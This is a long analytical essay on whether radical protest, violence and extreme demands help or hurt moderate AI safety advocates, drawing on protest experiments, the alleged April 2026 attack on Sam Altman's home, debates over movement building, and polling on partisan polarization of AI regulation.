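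Radical tactics by one group increased support for the moderate group in both experiments. In one experiment, the moderate group's average support was 5.25 on a 7-point scale when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when the other group used moderate ones. In the climate experiment, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 on a 100-point scale. Both effects were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical tactics also made participants in the climate experiment more willing to sign the moderate group's petitions or attend its events. They rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with the group more, as the contrast account predicts. The effect didn't depend on which party people supported, and support for the movement's broader aims didn't fall.

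A radical agenda had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The averages for all four versions, as reported by Simpson and colleagues, were:

| The other group's tactics and agenda | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.52 |
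| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.80 |

In the animal experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates almost only when the group using them had a moderate agenda. When the group's agenda was radical, they raised support by only 0.05 points. This difference between agendas just missed statistical significance and was weaker in the climate experiment, so it may be due to chance.

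Radical tactics and radical agendas both reduced support for the radical group itself. In the animal experiment, radical tactics lowered its support from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. A radical agenda lowered it by more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and did not measurably increase support for the moderates. The researchers suspect that outsiders give more weight to tactics because tactics are things a group has done, while a group can word its agenda to look good.

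The main caveat to the experiments is that participants read about the two groups one right after the other, which makes them easier to contrast. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a moderate group's bill in June may only vaguely remember that "those AI people" did something unpleasant. The experiments didn't test a gap like that, or include politicians or journalists telling participants that the two groups were really one.

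*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) later reported less consistent results from two experiments in which people read invented news articles about two groups in the same campaign. In the British experiment, on sustainable food at a university, a moderate group gained support when the other group was violent. In the American experiment, on fracking, the moderates didn't measurably gain support, but the radicals lost support relative to them.

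### No benefit in France

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the largest experiment on the question, found that extreme protest did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. The preregistered study surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens and tested four actions: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme actions.

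The sample was large enough that an effect the size of the American one would probably have shown up. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the five conditions, each had about 1,600 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. However, the two designs differ, since the Americans who didn't read about radicals read about a peaceful group instead.

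The loss of policy support is more worrying for the cause than the lack of benefit to moderates. In the other climate experiments, support for policy mostly did not fall, even when people disliked the protesters. Perhaps French voters reacted differently because they could imagine paying for these policies, or perhaps the large sample revealed a loss that smaller studies had missed. Either way, the French result makes the German ones less reassuring for campaigners.

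The studies don't clearly show guilt by association either. The French researchers report no gain for the moderate group, but they don't report a loss. Joly and colleagues found no spillover to the school strikers of Fridays for Future in their German road blockade experiment. Anthropocene quotes Nylund as saying that his two studies found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement.

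### Friends of the Earth and the M25

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey people before and after the protests; 1,415 people answered both surveys. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026).

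Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and much milder environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. The campaign and its news coverage were real, so the usual complaint about invented stories doesn't apply.

The UN climate conference COP27 also began that week, so people who followed the news more closely would have heard more about climate in general. The researchers reply that if the conference explained the result, people who were more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have been more supportive of climate policies. They weren't, and if anything they were slightly less supportive. This is a decent argument, but news coverage could still have helped Friends of the Earth in some other way. The survey also asked about both groups back to back, so it shares the main weakness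 of the American experiments.

The result for climate policy matters more here than the result for Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies rose between the surveys, but the researchers attribute most of the increase to COP27. They also found weak evidence that awareness of Just Stop Oil polarized people. Those who already identified with Friends of the Earth became a little more supportive of climate policy, and those who didn't became a little less supportive. A moderate group can therefore gain supporters without increasing support for its cause.

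### Armed wings

The evidence on violence comes mostly from much larger conflicts than the one over AI. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The campaigns succeeded 46% of the time when an armed group fought alongside them and 60% of the time when none did. In a sample this small, that gap could be due to chance. The gap was wider, 41% against 60%, when the armed group had come out of the movement itself, but it still fell just short of statistical significance. After adjusting for factors such as population and democracy, they found no clear effect in either direction.

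Chenoweth and Schock did find that campaigns with an armed wing had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one in countries of similar size. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so violence may reduce a campaign's chances by discouraging participation. Low turnout may also lead some members to take up arms. They conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks but seldom because of them. In *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), Chenoweth reviewed the research again and found that organized armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence such as rioting are more ambiguous.

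AI safety has no armed wing and isn't trying to overthrow anyone, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the finding on participation might. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt by legal means, counted 300 people at a London protest that it called the largest on AI safety up to then. A movement of that size would be badly weakened if half of its participants left because they feared being linked with violence.

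### What decides whether the effect is good or bad

Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarizes a systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), which found that radicals usually either raise or lower support for moderates. Studies that find no effect are harder to publish, so this may overstate how often the effect occurs. In the review, violence made a negative effect more likely. Moderates could benefit even if the public didn't like the radicals, but only if the public found the radicals' concerns understandable and felt they hadn't crossed a moral line.

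The evidence that a radical wing hurts moderates is strongest when the radicals are violent, yet in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment the moderates gained support even though the radicals threw stones. The most likely explanation is that participants read about two groups with separate names and descriptions, and answered comprehension questions about each. The public seldom sees such a clear distinction when real violence occurs. If a lone attacker belongs to no organization, people have no radical group to compare the moderates with, and may hold the attack against everyone who shares the attacker's fears.

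Contrast with radicals can help moderates only if the two groups are visibly separate. Research on the Texas women's movement by McCammon and colleagues, cited by Chenoweth and Schock, found that moderates gained an opening to appeal to politicians by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. Friends of the Earth's decades-old reputation set it apart from Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab suggests that the benefit may be greatest in large movements, where the difference between the factions is clear.

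AI safety is less well placed, although its factions do disagree. PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal direct action, and PauseAI says two people left to found Stop AI for that reason. Transformer describes Stop AI as extremely adversarial toward the rest of the field. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) points out that Stop AI's tactics resemble those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil more than the field's usual efforts to gain influence from the inside. In November 2026, Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) attacked effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work, as too close to the companies. But a newspaper reader would have to know a good deal to follow these quarrels, and "PauseAI" and "Stop AI" sound like the same organization. In September 2026, McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026)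 gave public radio listeners a guide to the factions, and its title suggests that outsiders find the distinctions unclear.

Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to benefit less from a radical wing, and possibly to be harmed by it, if the movement's opponents convince the public that the two are closely aligned. In Germany, University of Hamburg researchers found that press stories about Fridays for Future usually dealt with its demands, while those about Last Generation dealt mainly with extremism and criminality. That contrast should have helped Fridays for Future, but right-wing populist outlets tended to portray all climate protest as criminal. Opponents of AI safety groups could truthfully say that the founders of Stop AI came from PauseAI and that many moderates share the radicals' fear of extinction. Party loyalty made no difference in the American experiments, but the participants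 had received no guidance from party leaders.

The strength of the state is the condition with the least evidence behind it. The political scientist Devashree Gupta set out the logic in a simple game. Moderates first choose whether to set themselves apart from the radicals, and the government then chooses whether to make concessions. If the moderates stand apart, concessions help them and hurt the radicals. If the government refuses to concede, a strong government can suppress the whole movement, while a weak one leaves the radicals in the lead. However, Chenoweth and Schock found that a state's capacity made no difference to the effect of armed groups.

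If Gupta's logic holds, AI protesters face strong opponents. A few people blocking a doorway can't create the kind of crisis that made employers negotiate over the eight-hour day, so any concession depends on officials already wanting to act, as they might after a serious AI accident. A moderate group with a bill ready could then benefit from seeming less frightening than the radicals, but the accident would be the main reason for the concession.

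### Drastic demands with lawful tactics

The best-known positive result applies poorly to much of AI safety because it came from radical tactics, while the AI safety groups with the most drastic demands mostly obey the law. MIRI pursues its treaty by publishing reports. PauseAI also campaigns for a treaty, and according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, its 2026 conference trained members in lobbying and promoted nonviolence.

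In the table above, these groups belong in the row with moderate tactics and a radical agenda. Support for the moderates was higher in that row than when both tactics and agenda were moderate, by 0.22 points in the animal experiment and 1.75 points in the climate one. With roughly 280 and 410 people per version, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore give moderates little reason to expect MIRI's demands to help or hurt them. The demands are more likely to hurt MIRI itself, because a radical agenda sharply reduced support for the group that held it.

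A demand for airstrikes may not have the same effect as a demand to end meat eating, though. Making it is lawful, but it describes violence, and people who hear about it secondhand may react as if the group had threatened someone. If so, it would help or hurt the moderates more as a tactic does, but no experiment has tested this.

Drastic demands could also affect moderates from within the movement. In the exchange *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares worries that their message might draw people away from easier wins, or persuade them that trying is pointless because only a decades-long ban would work and it will never happen. The critic is still "pretty agnostic" about whether the message does more harm than good.

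Some radicals have the opposite worry, that moderates will do too well. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* compares AI development to a treasure hunt in a cave that will collapse if anyone keeps digging. When a large rock falls, it would be a good time to turn back, but the moderates use it to persuade the reckless diggers to put on helmets. A radical wing that wins support for the moderates has helped the cause if helmets are enough, but it could have backfired if the only way to be safe is to leave the cave.

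## How an act of violence is used against AI safety advocates

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, but nobody was hurt. In the experiments on radical groups, participants always reacted to an organization. The man accused of this attack seems not to have acted for any organization, but within days AI safety groups had to explain whether they had any connection to him.

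### The criminal case

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of traveling to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say that after attacking the house, he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) lists the federal charges as attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. State prosecutors added charges of attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, which according to Newsday (2026) carry 19 years to life in prison.

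Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. On July 8 a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether he carried out the attack or why.

The two sides explain the attack differently. *Young Man Who Came From Texas to Allegedly Kill Sam Altman* (SFist, 2026) reported that an FBI official called it "planned, targeted and extremely serious", and court filings quote writings in which the suspect warned of "impending extinction". In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a woman they thought might have helped him, though nobody has shown that she did.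 The suspect's public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Both explanations could be true, since a person can make plans while psychotic. The difference matters for AI safety advocates because the prosecution's account connects the attack to their movement's central claim, while the defense attributes it mainly to an illness.

### How the blame spread

The suspect had little known connection to PauseAI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped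 once the group realized that investigators might need them. The deletions could have looked like a cover-up if a reporter had discovered them before PauseAI disclosed them.

That is PauseAI's own account, and the group has an obvious interest in it, but investigators can check most of it against the messages.

Some online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist" on the basis of thirty-four messages. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, spread the blame much more widely with a remark about "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. The word covers MIRI's researchers, PauseAI's marchers and some of the engineers who build the systems. Altman called for calmer rhetoric and published a rare photo of his husband and child, with the comment "Images have power, I hope." Reporters examined PauseAI and Stop AI together, although the two groups had split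 over whether to break the law.

Even careful reporting can link other advocacy groups to the violence. SFist's article on the charges reported PauseAI's denial that the suspect was a member, then mentioned "a similar group", Stop the AI Race, which had recently held a peaceful demonstration outside OpenAI and Anthropic. SFist didn't accuse the group of anything, but a hurried reader would have seen its name in a story about an attempted murder.

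Advocates can fairly reply that if talk of extinction makes them responsible for the attack, it makes AI executives responsible too, because the executives have issued the same warnings. Altman did so in 2015. In May 2023, he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

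The reply exposes a double standard but may not protect the advocates much. A company with a popular product can survive being called alarmist more easily than an advocacy group whose main asset is its reputation. Executives also usually describe the danger as one their own companies can help manage, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Someone who believes Yudkowsky and Soares has more reason to despair, which may be why Yudkowsky has argued at such length that violence would not work.

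Whether such warnings make people violent is a separate question from who gets blamed. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism, cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But fear of technology includes fear of losing a job or being watched, and the association doesn't show which came first. People who already approve of political violence may be more afraid of many things. Very few people who say in a survey that violence is sometimes justified ever commit violence.

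### Extinction, data centers and jobs

Much of the recent violence against technology has come from people with other grievances. ICCT (2026), a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, attributes at least 13 attacks since 2011 to Vulkangruppe, a German group that targets infrastructure such as railways and power lines in the name of defending nature. Its attack on a Tesla factory in 2024 stopped production for several days and, according to Tesla, caused several hundred million euros in damage. A week before the attack on Altman's home, police arrested a 26-year-old resident of Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign against modern technology.

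The shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's home, also in 2026, involved a note that read "No Data Centers". People oppose data centers because of noise, water use, electricity bills or the way a company got its permit, which have little to do with superintelligence. MIRI's treaty would not satisfy them, because it would put large collections of chips in monitored facilities rather than close the buildings. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, found some of the most threatening language in local disputes over new data centers, often aimed at community officials. A worker who is angry about losing a job to a chatbot has a different complaint, about existing AI systems.

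GNET also distinguishes people whose whole aim is to destroy a technology from extremists who add hostility to technology to an older cause, such as anarchism or eco-fascism. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks do not prove that a unified movement exists. Differences in motive matter for any estimate of backfire, because AI safety groups might have some influence over a frightened young man on their own server but almost none over someone angry about a substation.

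The public is unlikely to distinguish between these grievances. In a June article, GNET (2026) noted that most attacks on AI-related targets had gone largely unnoticed until the one on Altman. So the attack people are most likely to have heard of is also the one whose alleged motive is closest to what AI safety advocates say. The association has lasted. In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published McCabe's (2026) *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, which analyzes the record of anti-AI violence and how new terrorist causes emerge.

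There is little research on how likely further attacks are. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, points out that terrorism researchers have mostly studied how extremists might use AI and have written very little about people who turn violent because of AI.

### The case against building a movement

About seven months before the attack, the policy writer Anton Leicht had argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He worried that it would damage expert groups, whose influence depends on officials finding them credible, though he had in mind the ordinary excesses of a protest movement rather than a firebombing.

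Leicht gives two reasons why the damage would spread. First, only a small expert audience knows much about AI safety, so the most visible activists will shape what everyone else thinks it is. He points to the harm the field suffered from the 2022 collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to AI safety and related causes. Second, the field has political opponents looking for material. A movement needs awkward allies and simple slogans, and it will make mistakes. Opponents can use any of these against the whole safety platform.

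Moderates can sometimes escape this by keeping their distance, as Friends of the Earth could with Just Stop Oil. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups can, because the same funders are likely to support both the activists and the policy organizations. If a foundation's list of grants included both a think tank and the group behind a blockade, opponents could use it to connect the two. Some people overlap as well. Leicht says that MATS, a well-regarded program that trains AI safety researchers, had begun to steer young people toward movement building.

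Leicht also thinks movement building could undermine the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht credits popular opposition, expressed through figures such as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and argues that it worked because senators believed it was genuine. In his view, politicians treat the 5,000 people in an anti-AI group as a sample of a much larger public mood, not as votes to win, and the sample is useless to them if a foundation paid to assemble it. PauseAI also opposed the ban, but Leicht thinks its role was too small beside Bannon's for the ban's supporters to exploit.

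Leicht also argues that useful AI rules keep changing with the technology, which makes it hard for a movement to keep its demands current. A campaign formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations on training runs, would already have been out of date when he wrote, but members who had marched for that demand might see any change as betrayal. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but no such count exists for the risk of extinction. Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward whatever angers its members most, such as jobs, the environment or big companies.

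If he is right about the drift, it would also erase the distinction between worrying about extinction and opposing data centers. A safety movement that had recruited people through anger at data centers could no longer say, after another attack like the one in Indianapolis, that the gunman's cause had nothing to do with its own.

His alternative is a mix of narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency. He gives the example of Encode, a youth organization that has made progress by working on laws against sexual abuse imagery of children. Such groups don't look like parts of one AI safety movement, so a scandal in one does less harm to the others.

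### What movement builders reply

PauseAI's main answer is that discouraging organized protest would not calm frightened people. In its statement on the attack, the group argued that the alternative to a peaceful movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. It sees its protests, petitions and lobbying as a lawful outlet for fear that would exist anyway.

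This argument has some merit. The only reported attempt to restrain the suspect was a warning from a PauseAI moderator. But the warning evidently wasn't enough, and a movement may also increase the number of frightened people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people are badly frightened of AI and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking someone. The expected number of attacks is 0.1. If a movement raises the number of frightened people to 50,000 but halves each person's chance of violence by giving them peaceful things to do, the expected number rises to 0.25. The movement would have to cut the individual risk by more than four-fifths to reduce the expected number of attacks. If most of the fear comes from news coverage or from the AI companies themselves, though, the movement adds few frightened people and PauseAI's argument is much stronger.

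Movement builders also say that experts have not won by being credible. PauseAI argues that neither expert nor public agreement is enough to produce regulation, and that organized participation made the difference on nuclear weapons and climate change. Leicht concedes that safety advocates had won few recent policy victories when he wrote. He says people he has argued with also reply that public support matters in elections no matter who stirred it up. That seems right for a politician who fears losing a seat, but less so for an official deciding whose technical advice to trust.

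The April attack confirmed Leicht's warning that opponents would use even a very weak link to an attacker against safety advocates. It gives less support to his case against a protest movement. A suspect could have read about extinction online without any such movement, and if PauseAI had never opened a server, commentators could have blamed a book or a podcast. Bankman-Fried also damaged the field, and he was a donor, not a protester. A policy organization that avoids street protests reduces the number of people whose behavior it may have to answer for, but it still has to answer for its donors and readers.

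### Did anything get worse after April?

By the end of the year, neither public opinion of AI nor protest activity showed signs that the attack had badly discredited AI safety. In November, GNET described public opinion of AI as souring, and the poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society came six months after the attack. Protests also continued after the attack, with the July march and the nationwide October protest. So the movement doesn't seem to have suffered the heavy loss of participants that Chenoweth and Schock associate with armed wings, though one attack is a much smaller shock than an armed campaign.

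A voter can distrust OpenAI and also think PauseAI is dangerous, so distrust of AI doesn't imply trust in the people who warn about it. A proper test would ask the same people, before and after April 10, how much they trusted AI safety groups, but nobody appears to have published one. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each would be a poor substitute, because a change of less than about four points could be sampling noise. Opinion might also have turned against AI even faster without the attack.

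Legislation is even harder to interpret, because bills depend on elections, lobbying and what AI systems have done recently. If a legislator dropped a bill and gave the attack as the reason, that would be better evidence than any count of laws passed. Krishnan's remark shows that a White House adviser was willing to bring "doomers" into the discussion of the attack, but not that the attack changed a policy.

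The effects on money and access may matter most for expert groups, but they are the least visible. American nonprofits that follow the calendar year don't have to file their 2026 tax returns until May 2027, so a donor's quiet withdrawal in April would not show up yet. No public register records how often congressional staff agree to meet an advocacy group. Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior officials in the Trump administration were already dismissing advice they could trace to the field's major funders, so if those officials ignore safety groups now, the attack may not be the reason.

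On this evidence, the attack did not cause support to collapse, but it is quite possible that advocates lost some credibility with officials. This roughly fits the mixed research on violent protest, though one attack that injured nobody is weak evidence of what would happen after a killing.

### Warnings that seem not to come true

Advocates can also lose credibility without any violence if they predict disaster and people come to think it isn't coming. A group can't disown its own forecasts the way it can disown an attacker, by condemning him and showing that he was never a member.

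How much credibility a quiet period should cost depends on what the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe each year and that it carries no real risk. Five years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 100% if there was no risk and 0.9^5, or 59%, if the warning was right. The listener's confidence in the warning should therefore fall from 50% to

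0.59 / (0.59 + 1) = 37%.

If the stated risk had been 50% a year, the chance of five quiet years would have been only about 3%, and the listener's confidence in the warning should also fall to about 3%. A warning of more certain and immediate harm loses credibility faster when the harm doesn't occur.

Most careful warnings about AI don't predict disaster by a set date. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, so a year in which nobody builds it is not evidence against them. But many listeners will forget the condition and remember only that somebody said everyone would die. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies went on to build much stronger systems, and civilization has survived. The letter never said that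 the next model would end civilization, but an opponent can easily make it sound as though it did.

AI companies have contributed to this problem too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned about misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and people who think AI warnings are overblown have cited the episode ever since.

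Two features of extinction warnings make this worse. First, people can only look back on predictions of extinction that have not come true, because nobody would be alive after a correct one. Smaller disasters, or AI systems that behaved as advocates had described, could still support the warnings. Second, a warning that helps prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing computer systems that might have failed when the date changed to 2000, very little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated.

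Advocates can protect themselves to some extent by giving probabilities, stating their conditions and saying in advance which events would change their minds, but they will get less attention. A book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will reach people who would never read a forecast with a range of dates. A campaigner who thinks there are only a few years left has little reason to care how that title will sound in twenty years. Moderates who expect to still be asking Congress for new rules then have much more to lose from the title.

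## How AI safety could become a partisan issue

Advocates who want lasting AI laws need votes from both parties, and for now they can get them. If voters came to see AI safety as one party's cause, even a careful advocate with a spotless reputation would struggle to win over the other party.

### How climate became a party question

This kind of polarization usually starts when leaders of one party take a visible side and leaders of the other find it useful to take the opposite one. Few voters have time to study the issue, so they adopt the positions of politicians they trust or reject those of politicians they distrust. Activists and donors then align with the party that shares their view. Eventually, few politicians try to compromise, because they risk losing a primary, in which a party's own voters choose their candidate.

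Climate change became a more partisan issue in the United States after the late 1990s. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and as president he signed the UN climate treaty in 1992. In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. That December, Vice President Al Gore, a Democrat, went to Kyoto to help negotiate binding emissions cuts, and he later became the country's best-known climate campaigner. Fossil fuel companies funded groups that disputed the science. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said the effects had begun, compared with about four in ten Republicans. By 2021, the figures were roughly eight in ten Democrats and three in ten Republicans.

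The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of news coverage of climate change, argue that Republican voters were partly reacting against the Democratic politicians they saw championing the cause. If so, a famous advocate can reduce support for an issue in the other party without saying anything extreme.

Compromise on climate also became politically risky. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary runoff with 29% of the vote, though he also disagreed with his party's voters on other issues. Eight House Republicans voted for the main climate bill of 2009, but no Republican in either chamber voted for the climate law of 2022.

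Disruptive protest can't have caused much of the partisan divide on climate change. Extinction Rebellion began in 2018, a decade after the gap between the parties on Gallup's question had passed 30 points. An issue can polarize through ordinary party politics, so it would be harder to blame activists if the same happened to AI.

### How an extreme measure could start the process

Activists could still make AI safety a partisan issue sooner. A party leader looking for a politically useful fight needs an opponent whom voters dislike, and a group that wants airstrikes on data centers fits that role better than a panel of engineers.

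Suppose a few Democratic members of Congress endorsed a shutdown treaty. Republican candidates could run advertisements claiming that these Democrats would bomb a data center and let China win. Republican voters who had never thought about AI safety would learn which side their party was on. A Republican senator with a modest bill on safety testing would then have to explain in a primary why he agreed with Democrats on AI safety at all. He might drop the bill, even though it had nothing in common with the treaty.

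An extreme measure can make AI safety a partisan issue only if the public connects the measure with one party. The firebombing of Altman's home had no obvious link to either party, so politicians on both sides could condemn it without political risk. A blockade is more likely to seem partisan if the people taking part also attend left-wing protests, because viewers may make the connection without a politician's help. A drastic demand is also more likely to seem partisan if only one party's politicians adopt it.

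### Rules that have to last

A party that controls the government can still pass laws on a polarized issue, but the other party may undo them when it takes power. Polarization may even help a law pass, since a party identified with an issue has a reason to act on it. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022, and a Republican Congress repealed much of it in 2025. The United States also joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

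AI rules meant to prevent human extinction would have to last through several elections. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. Suppose, for illustration, that the party behind the delay has a 50% chance of winning each election and the other party would end the delay as soon as it won. The delay would then have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of surviving all three elections. If both parties broadly accepted the delay, so that each election carried only a 10% risk of repeal, the chance would be 73% (0.9³).

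A law can survive after the party that passed it loses power if it gives people something they would miss. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 partly because millions of people had insurance through it. A limit on training runs gives voters no such visible benefit, so it may be easier to repeal.

The problem is worse for a treaty. Ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, and neither party comes close to holding that many seats. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them just as easily. China would have little reason to shut down its projects in exchange for an American promise that the next president might abandon.

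### Where voters stand

Voters in both parties still mostly want regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66% supported more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025. Only 12% wanted less. Rasmussen Reports, a pollster with a conservative reputation, got a similar result in September. Its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters favored government regulation.

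The parties differ more over how fast AI is developing and how dangerous it is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious Americans think the risks are. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, adds two questions about priorities and the president.

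| Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% | 7 points |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 points |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | – | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% | 24 points |
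| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 15% | 40% | 36 points |

The polls were worded differently, so small differences between the gaps mean little. But regulation doesn't look like a settled party issue, because independents usually fall between the two parties on such issues, and here they were less keen on regulation than Republicans.

Republicans also haven't fully adopted the president's position. In the online poll, 77% of them approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure.

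Poll results on slowing or stopping AI development depend on whether the question mentions a drawback. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In a Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the same people were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. A politician who wanted to make a pause a partisan issue could probably do so by always mentioning China.

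Data centers divide politicians much more than they seem to divide voters. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Yet *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71% of Ohioans polled favored a temporary ban on building data centers. Trump won about 55% of Ohio's vote in 2024. If the people polled resembled that electorate, then even if everyone else favored the ban, nearly half of Trump's voters must have favored it too.

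Voters also don't agree on which party to trust with AI. In September, Republicans led 42% to 40% in a *New York Times*/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), while Democrats led 42% to 29% in a Quinnipiac University poll (2026, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*). When AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, 39% chose it. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half preferred their own on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

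### From Bannon to Sanders

The alliance behind stricter AI rules is unusually broad. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute lists Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders among those who endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Labor unions and a conservative think tank also signed the declaration, whose priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

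The declaration was able to attract all these people because it makes few specific demands. Many of the new allies don't share the movement's worst fears. They would find it much harder to agree on a treaty that put American chips under international monitoring, since Bannon's nationalist audience dislikes international bodies. An extreme demand could break up this alliance even if the public never heard of it, because each member would have to decide whether to support the demand.

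In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by burdening smaller rivals. He has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Political groups funded by the industry similarly accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that will favor Anthropic.

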